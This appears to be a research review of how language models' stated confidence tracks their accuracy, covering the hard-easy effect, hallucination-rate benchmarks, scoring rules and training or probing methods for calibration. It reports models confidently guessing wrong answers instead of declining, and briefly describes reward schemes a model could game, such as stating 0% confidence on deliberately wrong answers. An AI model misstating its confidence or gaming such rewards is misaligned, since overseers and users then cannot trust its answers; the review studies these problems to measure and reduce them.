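Models are often badly overconfident on hard questions about medicine, law and science. The cause may be the field, for instance because a model was trained on too little specialist literature to judge its own answers there. Or the cause may be difficulty. Models get many of these questions wrong, and they might be just as overconfident on equally hard questions in other fields.

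The two explanations predict different results for easy specialist questions and hard everyday ones. For example, choosing the first drug to inject for a severe allergic reaction takes specialist knowledge, but it is easy for a model trained on medical textbooks. If the field is the problem, the model's confidence should be unreliable even on easy specialist questions like this. If difficulty is the problem, its confidence should be about right on them, or even too low, and too high on hard questions from ordinary life, such as the exact age at which a 25-year-old man will die.

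Within medicine, GPT-4.1-nano's underconfidence on simple diagnoses and overconfidence on MetaMedQA already count in favour of difficulty.

### The hard-easy effect

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described how people become more overconfident as questions get harder and are underconfident on easy ones. Some psychologists explain such biases by motives, such as wanting to think well of oneself. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) prefer a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on motives, so it could also apply to a language model. They treat confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, accuracy falls, but confidence falls only as far as the person or model notices the difficulty.

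Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 1,000 hard ones with 30% accuracy. It correctly classifies a question as easy or hard three times out of four.

| Model's impression | Easy questions | Hard questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seems easy | 750 | 250 | 675 + 75 = 750 | 75% |
| Seems hard | 250 | 750 | 225 + 225 = 450 | 45% |

The best the model can do is state 75% confidence when a question seems easy and 45% when it seems hard. This makes it perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0. But if a researcher sorts the same answers by actual difficulty, the model's average confidence is 67.5% on the easy questions and 52.5% on the hard ones. It now looks underconfident by 22.5 points on the easy questions and overconfident by the same amount on the hard ones, although nothing has biased it in either direction.

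Any test of only hard questions will therefore make such a model look overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam, which kept questions because models failed them, is an extreme case. Even so, the model's confidence would mislead an overseer who asks only hard questions.

Noise can't explain everything, because it weakens how much confidence responds to difficulty but does not reverse the response. GPT-5.5 was more confident on MetaMedQA, where it made mistakes, than on the simple diagnoses, where it made none. Noise also doesn't explain why a model would be overconfident on average across easy and hard questions.

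### Everyday questions can be just as bad

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan, then tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They report average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. Weighting their results for each set by its number of questions gives 81% and 72% instead, but the gap is still nine points. The table shows averages over the 11 models for each set.

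| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging answers supplied by the researchers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

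The models were underconfident on the science questions in SciQ and overconfident on general trivia, the reverse of what we would expect if the field were the cause. However, many SciQ questions are as basic as which part of a cell supplies its energy. An educated outsider can judge the answers to many of them, so SciQ results are weak evidence about specialist knowledge.

The logic puzzles matter more for overseers. They require no knowledge of law, and anyone with patience can check an answer against the puzzle's rules. Seven of the models solved fewer than half the puzzles and were overconfident by between 26 and 55 points. Severe overconfidence therefore also occurs where an overseer could catch the mistakes. The other four solved more than 95% of the puzzles, so they could not be overconfident by more than five points. The comparison uses only 86 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues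 excluded any that a model had not answered in a usable form.

Difficulty doesn't fully determine confidence. The models were almost equally accurate on SciQ and SAT-EN, but their confidence differed by nine points between the two. Some models also report higher confidence than others on the same task. On HaluEval, about half of the supplied answers were false, so "accuracy" was 52% for every model, but average confidence ranged from 54% for o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

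### Changing only the difficulty

The six sets differ in much besides difficulty, including subject, format and number of options. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. Each question gives the sex of an American and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the age at death and gives its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

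No particular person has to die for the researchers to mark the answer. They calculate the true probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. If the model predicts age *k* and has to come within *r* years, the probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the person survives from the current age to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any prediction could achieve.

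When the models had to come within one year of the right answer, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. This is the hard-easy effect within one kind of question that isn't tied to any profession.

The overconfidence is also hard to explain by hidden difficulty. The question states how close the prediction must be, so a model can see that coming within one year is much less likely than coming within 20. Some models used this information well. Michael and colleagues found that when a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence grew by an average of about 7.3 points in models they class as chat models and 1.7 points in reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation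 between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.48 for the chat models and 0.94 for the reasoning models.

Reasoning may not explain the difference. The four models that solved nearly all the logic puzzles (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had coefficients between 0.053 and 0.192. They also quoted figures from the life tables most often, and a model that has memorized the tables can recall its chance of success instead of estimating it. Michael and colleagues repeated the analysis after excluding answers that showed signs of this and got nearly the same averages, 0.197 and 0.728. But that left at most 45 answers each for DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence that reasoning matters, because they almost never quoted the tables and still had fairly low coefficients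 of 0.180 and 0.327.

All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Reasoning is now standard in leading models, so the hard-easy effect may be weaker in them than in GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. The effect has probably not disappeared, because recent models still have large calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, though the way its questions were selected inflates those errors.

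### Guessing or declining in six fields

LifeEval keeps the subject fixed, so it can't show whether law or medicine adds anything to the effect of difficulty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compares models across fields, using 6,000 short factual questions that GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One law question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision.

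Models answer from memory, without a search engine, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. They don't state a probability, so the benchmark measures confidence only through the choice between answering and declining. The main score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* incorrect, *p* partially correct and *a* abstentions. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and an abstention scores zero. A model with probability *q* of being right can expect to gain *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 by answering, so it should answer only when *q* is above 50%. The prompt doesn't reveal the size of the penalty, so models have to choose their own threshold.

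Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the share of questions answered incorrectly out of all those that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so it separates the tendency to guess from the amount a model knows. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. The questions were harder for Haiku, yet it gave wrong answers to about 22% of them, compared with about 49% for GPT-5, which shows that a model does not have to guess when questions are difficult.

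However, a low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. When Haiku answered, it was wrong more than half the time, about as often as GPT-5. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined to answer most of the questions.

No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A hospital or law firm that chose a model by its overall score could therefore miss a better one for its own field.

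Newer models score much higher. At launch, the best score was 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on the original benchmark. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced that benchmark with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the new version's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

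The leading models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its score of 46 means it answers about 22% of the questions incorrectly, so its hallucination rate is about 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which implies that its accuracy is about 59% and that it answers about 5% of the questions incorrectly. Leaving partial answers aside, an overseer who accepts every answer would be misled by about one in four of Fable's answers and one in fourteen of Carbon's. Someone who can't check answers would be safer with Carbon, even though its accuracy is lower.

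These results are weaker evidence about the field explanation than the breakdown by field suggests. Artificial Analysis scales current models' results separately within each field, from the worst model tested to the best, so the results show which models are comparatively strong in law, but not whether models in general guess more in law than in health. The index also combines knowledge with how readily a model abstains, so the leader may change from one field to another only because the models' knowledge differs.

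The choice of questions makes the comparison harder still. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they used leading models' results to make sure the set was difficult. It therefore contains few easy specialist questions and no hard everyday ones, the two kinds for which the explanations predict different results. Many of the answers are also hard to remember but easy to check. For example, a layperson who finds the Arkansas decision can read the county's name in it.

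### Difficulty does not explain a poor ranking

Difficulty can explain much of the overconfidence, but confidence scores also have to separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Suppose a model gives high confidence to 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.80. If the questions get harder but those two percentages stay the same, the AUROC is still 0.80, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of answers that are right.

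| Accuracy | AUROC | High-confidence answers that are right | Low-confidence answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 97% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 15% | 0.80 | 41% | 4% |

Answers with high scores used to be right 97% of the time and are now right 41% of the time, but the scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Lower accuracy alone therefore cannot explain why AUROC fell to about 0.5 on MedXpertQA.

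Hard tests tend to have other features that do lower AUROC, such as lucky guesses and uniform difficulty. Lucky guesses limit the AUROC a model can reach on multiple-choice tests, though the newer models on MedXpertQA stayed well below their limits. In the example with 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions, the confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.66 over the whole set but only 0.50 within either group, because the model's only clue was whether a question seemed easy or hard. AUROC falls just as far among the easy questions as among the hard ones, so the loss comes from removing the variation in difficulty and not from difficulty itself. In LifeEval, by contrast, difficulty varies widely and is visible in the question, which helps to explain the reasoning models' correlation of 0.94.

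MedXpertQA's filter removed some of this variation, which may account for part of the drop. But the five newer models already ranked their answers less well on MMLU-Pro than on MedQA, despite similar accuracy. A narrower form of the field explanation could still explain this difference. A model's confidence may reflect that a question about a rare disease is hard, but not which facts about the disease the model has learned correctly.

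Overall, the evidence favours difficulty as the main cause of overconfidence. The same pattern appears in logic puzzles and questions about life expectancy, which involve no specialist literature, and its strength varies by model. Neither difficulty nor the field has comparable support as the cause of the loss of discrimination (the ability of confidence estimates to separate right answers from wrong ones) on specialist questions.

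### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effects of field, difficulty and checkability, researchers need questions on which the three vary independently. They could collect questions from medicine and everyday life, keep them regardless of whether models get them right, and have several experts confirm each answer. Free-text questions would be better than multiple choice because they leave less room for lucky guesses.

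Difficulty depends on the model, since puzzles that GPT-4o failed to solve were easy for o3. Measuring difficulty by the tested model's own confidence would be circular. Researchers could instead measure how often several models of similar ability answer each question correctly. They could then compare medical and everyday questions with the same average success rate, once for easy questions and once for hard ones. The spread of difficulty within each group should also match, because a difference in spread alone could change AUROC.

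Researchers can best measure how checkable an answer is by having people check it. They could give non-experts a question, a model's answer, a search engine and ten minutes, and record how often the non-experts judge the answer correctly. Some specialist answers, such as whether a court decision exists, would be easy to check, and some everyday ones would not.

Two fields, two levels of difficulty and two levels of checkability make eight groups. If two groups have true AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.6, and each contains 200 right and 200 wrong answers, a standard test would detect the difference about three times out of four. Eight groups of that size require at least 3,200 questions, and more if the model gets nearly all or nearly none of a group's questions right.

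If the field matters, a model's confidence should be less reliable on medical questions than on everyday ones that are equally hard and equally easy to check. If checkability matters, its confidence should be less reliable on questions that non-experts misjudge than on equally hard questions in the same field that they judge correctly. Researchers could test whether human feedback causes this second pattern by comparing one model before and after it is trained on that feedback. If it does, overconfidence should increase most on the questions where non-experts failed to recognise a wrong answer.

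Artificial Analysis could do part of this without new questions, by using its existing results to compare hallucination rates in law, health and software engineering on questions that other models answer correctly at the same rate.

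## What models learn when trained to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to judge its own answers on questions that people have already marked. This would help overseers if the skill carried over to unmarked questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. Large models did well at both. The trained predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

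A question about a rare disease is a new kind of task for a model trained to state its confidence on trivia or school mathematics. That training will help only if the model has learned something general about its own errors.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most training and testing does little to reward a model for expressing doubt. A typical test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so it should always guess. Developers who select models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

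A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and the model has probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average. That is above zero only when *q* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of one point makes answering worthwhile above 50%, as in AA-Omniscience, and a penalty of nine points makes it worthwhile above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to include the penalty, so that a model can adjust its threshold.

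The argument explains guessing better than it explains false probabilities. A model could guess on every question and honestly report 20% confidence without lowering its accuracy score. Stated confidence doesn't affect that score, so the model isn't rewarded for inflating it, and any confidence it states will be accurate only by luck or because of some other part of its training.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

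In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict how well they would answer multiple-choice questions, to find out what a model learns when its stated confidence does count. Most of the models have between three and nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical collection MedMCQA, and a set of arithmetic problems the researchers generated.

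The researchers kept whole topics out of training and used them for testing. For MedMCQA, they trained models on about 109,000 questions from 18 categories, such as surgery and pharmacology, and tested them on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. For MMLU-Pro, the test topics were computer science, history and philosophy. For arithmetic, they tested models on multiplication by a one-digit number after training them on addition, subtraction and harder multiplication.

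The models chose an answer directly, without written reasoning. This let Yax and colleagues read off the probability of each option and compute two quantities for every question. They define accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency depends on how the probability is spread over all the options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

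Here *M* is the number of options, *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of option *j*, and *H* is the entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts it all on one option. The table shows this calculation for five invented questions with four options each.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
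|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 70%, 10%, 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The model is equally consistent in the top and bottom rows, although it is almost certainly right in one and almost certainly wrong in the other. A confidence score that follows consistency can't distinguish the two cases.

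The average correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Every model improved on every set of questions.

Part of that rise comes from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. The 0.04 is for percentages the models wrote, and the 0.73 is for a probe that Yax and colleagues trained together with small additions to the model's weights. The written percentages may also have been worse than usual, because Yax and colleagues gave even the chat-tuned models plain text without the formatting they were trained on, and allowed only five tokens for the reply. The trained version can no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to run it alongside the original.

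### High confidence in firmly held errors

Despite the correlation of 0.73, trained confidence did not always rise with accuracy, which matters to anyone who can't check the answers. Yax and colleagues plotted the two for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the medical test topics, and the points formed a U. Confidence was high on questions that the model reliably got right, lower on those where it wavered, and high again on many questions with accuracy near zero, where the model reliably picked the same wrong option.

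The model's confidence scores correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). Although training had rewarded the model for predicting how accurate its answers were, it had learned to report how consistent they were.

The model's confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions was lower. This makes sense for a model without access to the answer key, because if it could detect that its top option was less likely to be right than a random guess, it would select another.

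On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on arithmetic, but 0.12 lower on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA.

A gap of 0.12 is modest, and a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is useful. When a model is competent in a field, the answers it gives consistently are mostly right, so consistency is a good guide to accuracy. Consistency fails as a guide when the model has a misconception, and a layperson is unlikely to recognise the misconception either.

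Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, because it learns from text that contains falsehoods and may assign as much confidence to a false claim as to a true one. They cite a similar result from an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in which people's confidence in what they had seen followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

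### How far the training reaches

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference between arithmetic and the other subjects to how similar the problems within each subject are. One-digit multiplication resembles other arithmetic problems more than ophthalmology resembles surgery. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. The confidence of models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA followed consistency on every test set, including arithmetic.

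They then used a separate model to turn each question into a vector, so that questions with similar meanings were near one another, and averaged the distance from each test question to its 100 nearest training questions. As this distance grew, confidence tended to move closer to consistency and further from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 over 38,581 test questions.

The course of training fits this account. Models picked up consistency early, and it carried over to other subjects. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA they later learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, apparently by memorising which ones they get wrong, but this didn't extend to the test topics.

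The evidence for distance itself is weaker. Arithmetic was the only subject in which confidence followed accuracy on new topics, and it differs from medicine in other ways besides having questions that are closer together. For example, the number of digits is a visible clue to difficulty. The effect of distance also depended on where in the network Yax and colleagues measured confidence. With a probe halfway through, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.55 instead of 0.73. Distance then hardly mattered (a correlation of 0.07), because confidence now followed consistency on nearby questions too.

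If the account is right, it helps explain why confidence is unreliable where expertise is missing. A model can learn how accurate it is on a kind of question only from marked answers to very similar questions, and marking takes expertise. Where nobody has marked any, its confidence rests on consistency alone. Any expert can do the marking, so the overseer doesn't have to be able to. For example, a patient can't check an answer to a licensing-exam question, but developers have thousands of marked answers to train on. Those answers may still help with only a narrow range of questions, since 109,000 medical questions weren't enough for ophthalmology.

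These results come from small models that answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. A model that works through a problem may find a contradiction and become less certain. Yax and colleagues list open-ended answers, reasoning and larger models as future work.

### Training on general questions, testing on medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to express their confidence better in words, using questions from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TriviaQA (trivia). The tests included MetaMedQA, which adds "none of the above" and "I don't know" to medical exam questions, and LegalBench, whose tasks include judging whether a case supports a given passage.

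They built the training examples in four steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. The share of answers that match the most common one becomes its consistency score *s*.
3. The researchers look up how often answers with that score are right in the same question set, and call this *a*(*s*).
4. The model trains on its own most common answer, together with a confidence of *a*(*s*) plus a little random noise.

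For example, answers that the model gives eight times out of ten on MMLU-Pro might be right only 35% of the time, so the model would learn to state about 35% confidence in them.

The researchers also trained some versions of the model to compare two questions and pick the one the model was more likely to answer correctly. They defined this as the question with the higher consistency score. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence before training, after training on ratings alone, and after training on both ratings and comparisons.

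| Test | AUROC: before | AUROC: ratings | AUROC: both | ECE: before | ECE: ratings | ECE: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Training on both ratings and comparisons improved every figure except the ECE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains in AUROC don't come from better answers. Training on either task alone did not improve performance on the other. Llama's ratings also improved with training on both.

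The gains were larger on new questions from the datasets used in training, where ECE fell from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. Those starting values exaggerate the problem. To balance the consistency scores, Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions that GPT-4.1-mini answered the same way ten times out of ten, which left harder questions. Accuracy was 54% on all of MMLU-Pro but 31% on the test questions they kept.

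Medicine and law were not entirely new to the trained model either, because MMLU-Pro contains questions on health and law. Steyvers and colleagues therefore show transfer to new kinds of medical and legal question, but not to fields that were absent from training.

### Do the two results conflict?

Yax and colleagues found that learning about accuracy does not carry over beyond the training material, while Steyvers and colleagues found better confidence estimates on medical and legal tests that the training had left out. These results are compatible because Steyvers and colleagues computed their training targets from consistency, the signal that did carry over in the other study. If two answers to questions from the same set had the same consistency score, they got the same target apart from the noise, even if one was right and the other wrong. The model therefore could not have learned from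 these targets to recognise an error that it repeats every time.

Another experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports this reading. They trained the model on raw consistency scores without first converting them into measured accuracy. AUROC on new questions from the training datasets stayed about the same, but ECE rose to between 0.23 and 0.40. The model therefore learned to rank answers from the consistency scores, while the conversion brought its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. A single rating from the trained model also ranked answers about as well as sampling ten answers did. Its AUROC was 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.71 for sampling, and 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79.

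In a new field, a model's stated confidence can be wrong even when it still ranks its answers about as well. Suppose that a model answers each question ten times, giving the same answer all ten times on half of the questions and six times on the other half. In the training fields, 85% of the ten-out-of-ten answers and 40% of the six-out-of-ten answers are right, and the model learns to state those percentages as its confidence. In a new field, it states the same percentages, but only 60% and 20% of the answers are right. AUROC falls only from 0.74 to 0.71, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.225. Published results show a similar pattern. After training on ratings alone, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.04 on new MMLU-Pro questions, 0.18 on MetaMedQA and 0.20 on LegalBench. Reusing percentages learned in the training fields may also explain why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA.

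The same consideration limits what the improvement on MetaMedQA means for patients. An AUROC of 0.79 means that the trained confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show how the model rates its most settled errors, which Steyvers and colleagues don't report separately. On TruthfulQA, where settled errors should be common, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76, so the trained model tended to state lower confidence when it repeated a misconception. But each question there offers only two options, and the model may waver on some of the misconceptions.

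### Rewarding an honest probability

Steyvers and colleagues gave the model a target number for each answer. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries out answers and confidence scores, and the developer rewards the results. The model should earn the most reward, on average, when it reports its confidence honestly, but some plausible reward schemes don't meet this condition.

Suppose that an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states confidence *p*. Under the Brier score, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the answer is right and *p*² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

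$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Suppose a model states confidence *p* in an answer and is penalized by the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability of being right is *q*, the average penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. If *q* is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

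A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. With the same *q*, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%. The model would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The Brier score has a loophole of its own. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers with 0% confidence would incur no penalty. Damani and colleagues (2025) therefore add a reward of one point for a right answer. If the model states its true probability and the reward for confidence is 1 minus the Brier penalty, the expected total is

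$$q + 1 - q(1-q) = 1 + q^2$$

This rises with *q*, so the model gains most by answering as accurately as it can and then reporting its chances honestly.

The value of *q* depends on when the model states its confidence. If it solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the right confidence before it starts is 60%. Once it has an answer, the ideal confidence is 100% if that answer is right and 0% if it is wrong. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call these two targets capability and response. They prove that the average Brier score against single answers exceeds the score against solve rates by the average of *q*(1 − *q*), the term in the formula above. A hospital choosing which questions to send to a model could use the solve rate, but a patient with one answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right.

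### From mathematics to graduate science

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. They score the first against the share of attempts that solve the problem and the second against whether the model's answer is correct, using the Brier score for both. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on other subjects without further training.

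The table gives results for the confidence stated after answering. SimpleQA has short factual questions that are very hard for models. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score the model would have got by always stating its average accuracy on that test as its confidence.

| Model and test | Accuracy after training | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after training | Brier score of constant confidence |
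|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPQA Diamond | 38.2% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, GPQA Diamond | 58.0% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
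| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

The larger model's result on GPQA Diamond is among the best evidence that trained confidence can carry over to questions whose answers non-experts can't check. The model had trained only on mathematics, yet its ECE was 0.025 and its confidence ranked answers better than before. The benchmark's physics and chemistry questions often involve calculation, which may have helped. The exact figures are also uncertain because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

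A large fall in ECE can be misleading. The smaller model's ECE on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than three quarters, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.58, and its Brier score was slightly worse than if it had stated 38% every time. The model had become less confident about everything, as had the small medical models that Senoglu and colleagues trained.

On SimpleQA, neither model lowered its confidence nearly enough. Both answered about 5% of the questions correctly. If the larger model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence can't have been far below 40%. The training problems were ones that a small Llama model solved up to 70% of the time, so the models had little practice with questions they would nearly always get wrong.

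Finlay and colleagues also trained versions rewarded only for right answers, which is common practice. On GPQA Diamond, the larger model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.248 to 0.400, and its AUROC fell to 0.503. The smaller model's ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609. As Kalai and colleagues' argument would suggest, training for accuracy alone made the models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers.

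The choice of target affected how well the training carried over. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidence scores, ECE outside mathematics was higher in all six comparisons. A version of Damani and colleagues' method, which asks for confidence only after the answer, reduced the larger model's ECE on GPQA Diamond to 0.130, but the model's accuracy there fell from 54.0% before training to 42.8%.

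### Probes on new questions

Probes, which predict correctness from a model's internal activations, might carry over better than stated confidence because they don't depend on how the model expresses itself. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using Qwen3-14B's activations after it finished its written reasoning and before it gave its answer. They then applied the probe unchanged to three other sets of factual questions.

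| Question set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Calibration from one dataset can evidently hold on another. The probe remained almost perfectly calibrated on EntityQuestions, even though accuracy there was 46 points lower than on TriviaQA. All four datasets, however, ask for similar short facts. On MATH-500's mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched accuracy.

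People who use a chatbot can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues used the probe's scores to train the model to state its confidence. They replaced the stated confidence in Qwen3-14B's own worked answers with the probe's score, then trained the basic version of the model on the edited answers. Average ECE on the three new sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783.

Xi and colleagues also tried using measured accuracy, the share of right answers to each training question, as the target. It was more accurate than the probe's scores but produced a worse-calibrated model, with an ECE of 0.227 on the new sets. They suggest that the model can learn a general rule for producing the probe's scores because those reflect only what the activations contain, whereas measured accuracy also depends on things the activations don't show, which the model can only memorise. This matches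 Yax and colleagues' finding that models memorised their accuracy on the training questions and relied on consistency elsewhere.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) found poorer transfer with predictors trained to read a model's activations before it answers. Averaged over five open models, predictors trained on 500 examples had an ECE of about 0.19 on new questions from the same set and about 0.27 on a different set from the same domain, such as another collection of trivia. Kale calls this transfer reliable because ordinary probes did worse, at 0.31, but 0.27 is a large error. Kale found no consistent benefit from transfer between domains, for instance from factual recall to mathematics. Xi and colleagues used 20 times as many training questions and read the activations after the reasoning, and either difference could explain their better results.

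A probe is not always more accurate than the model's stated confidence. Yang and colleagues compared the two on GPQA, scoring each against the model's solve rate. For Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, the probe was clearly better, and stated confidence was worse than random numbers. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence did better, with a Brier score of 0.107 compared with 0.146 for the probe (lower is better). An overseer can't assume that a method that worked for one model will work for another.

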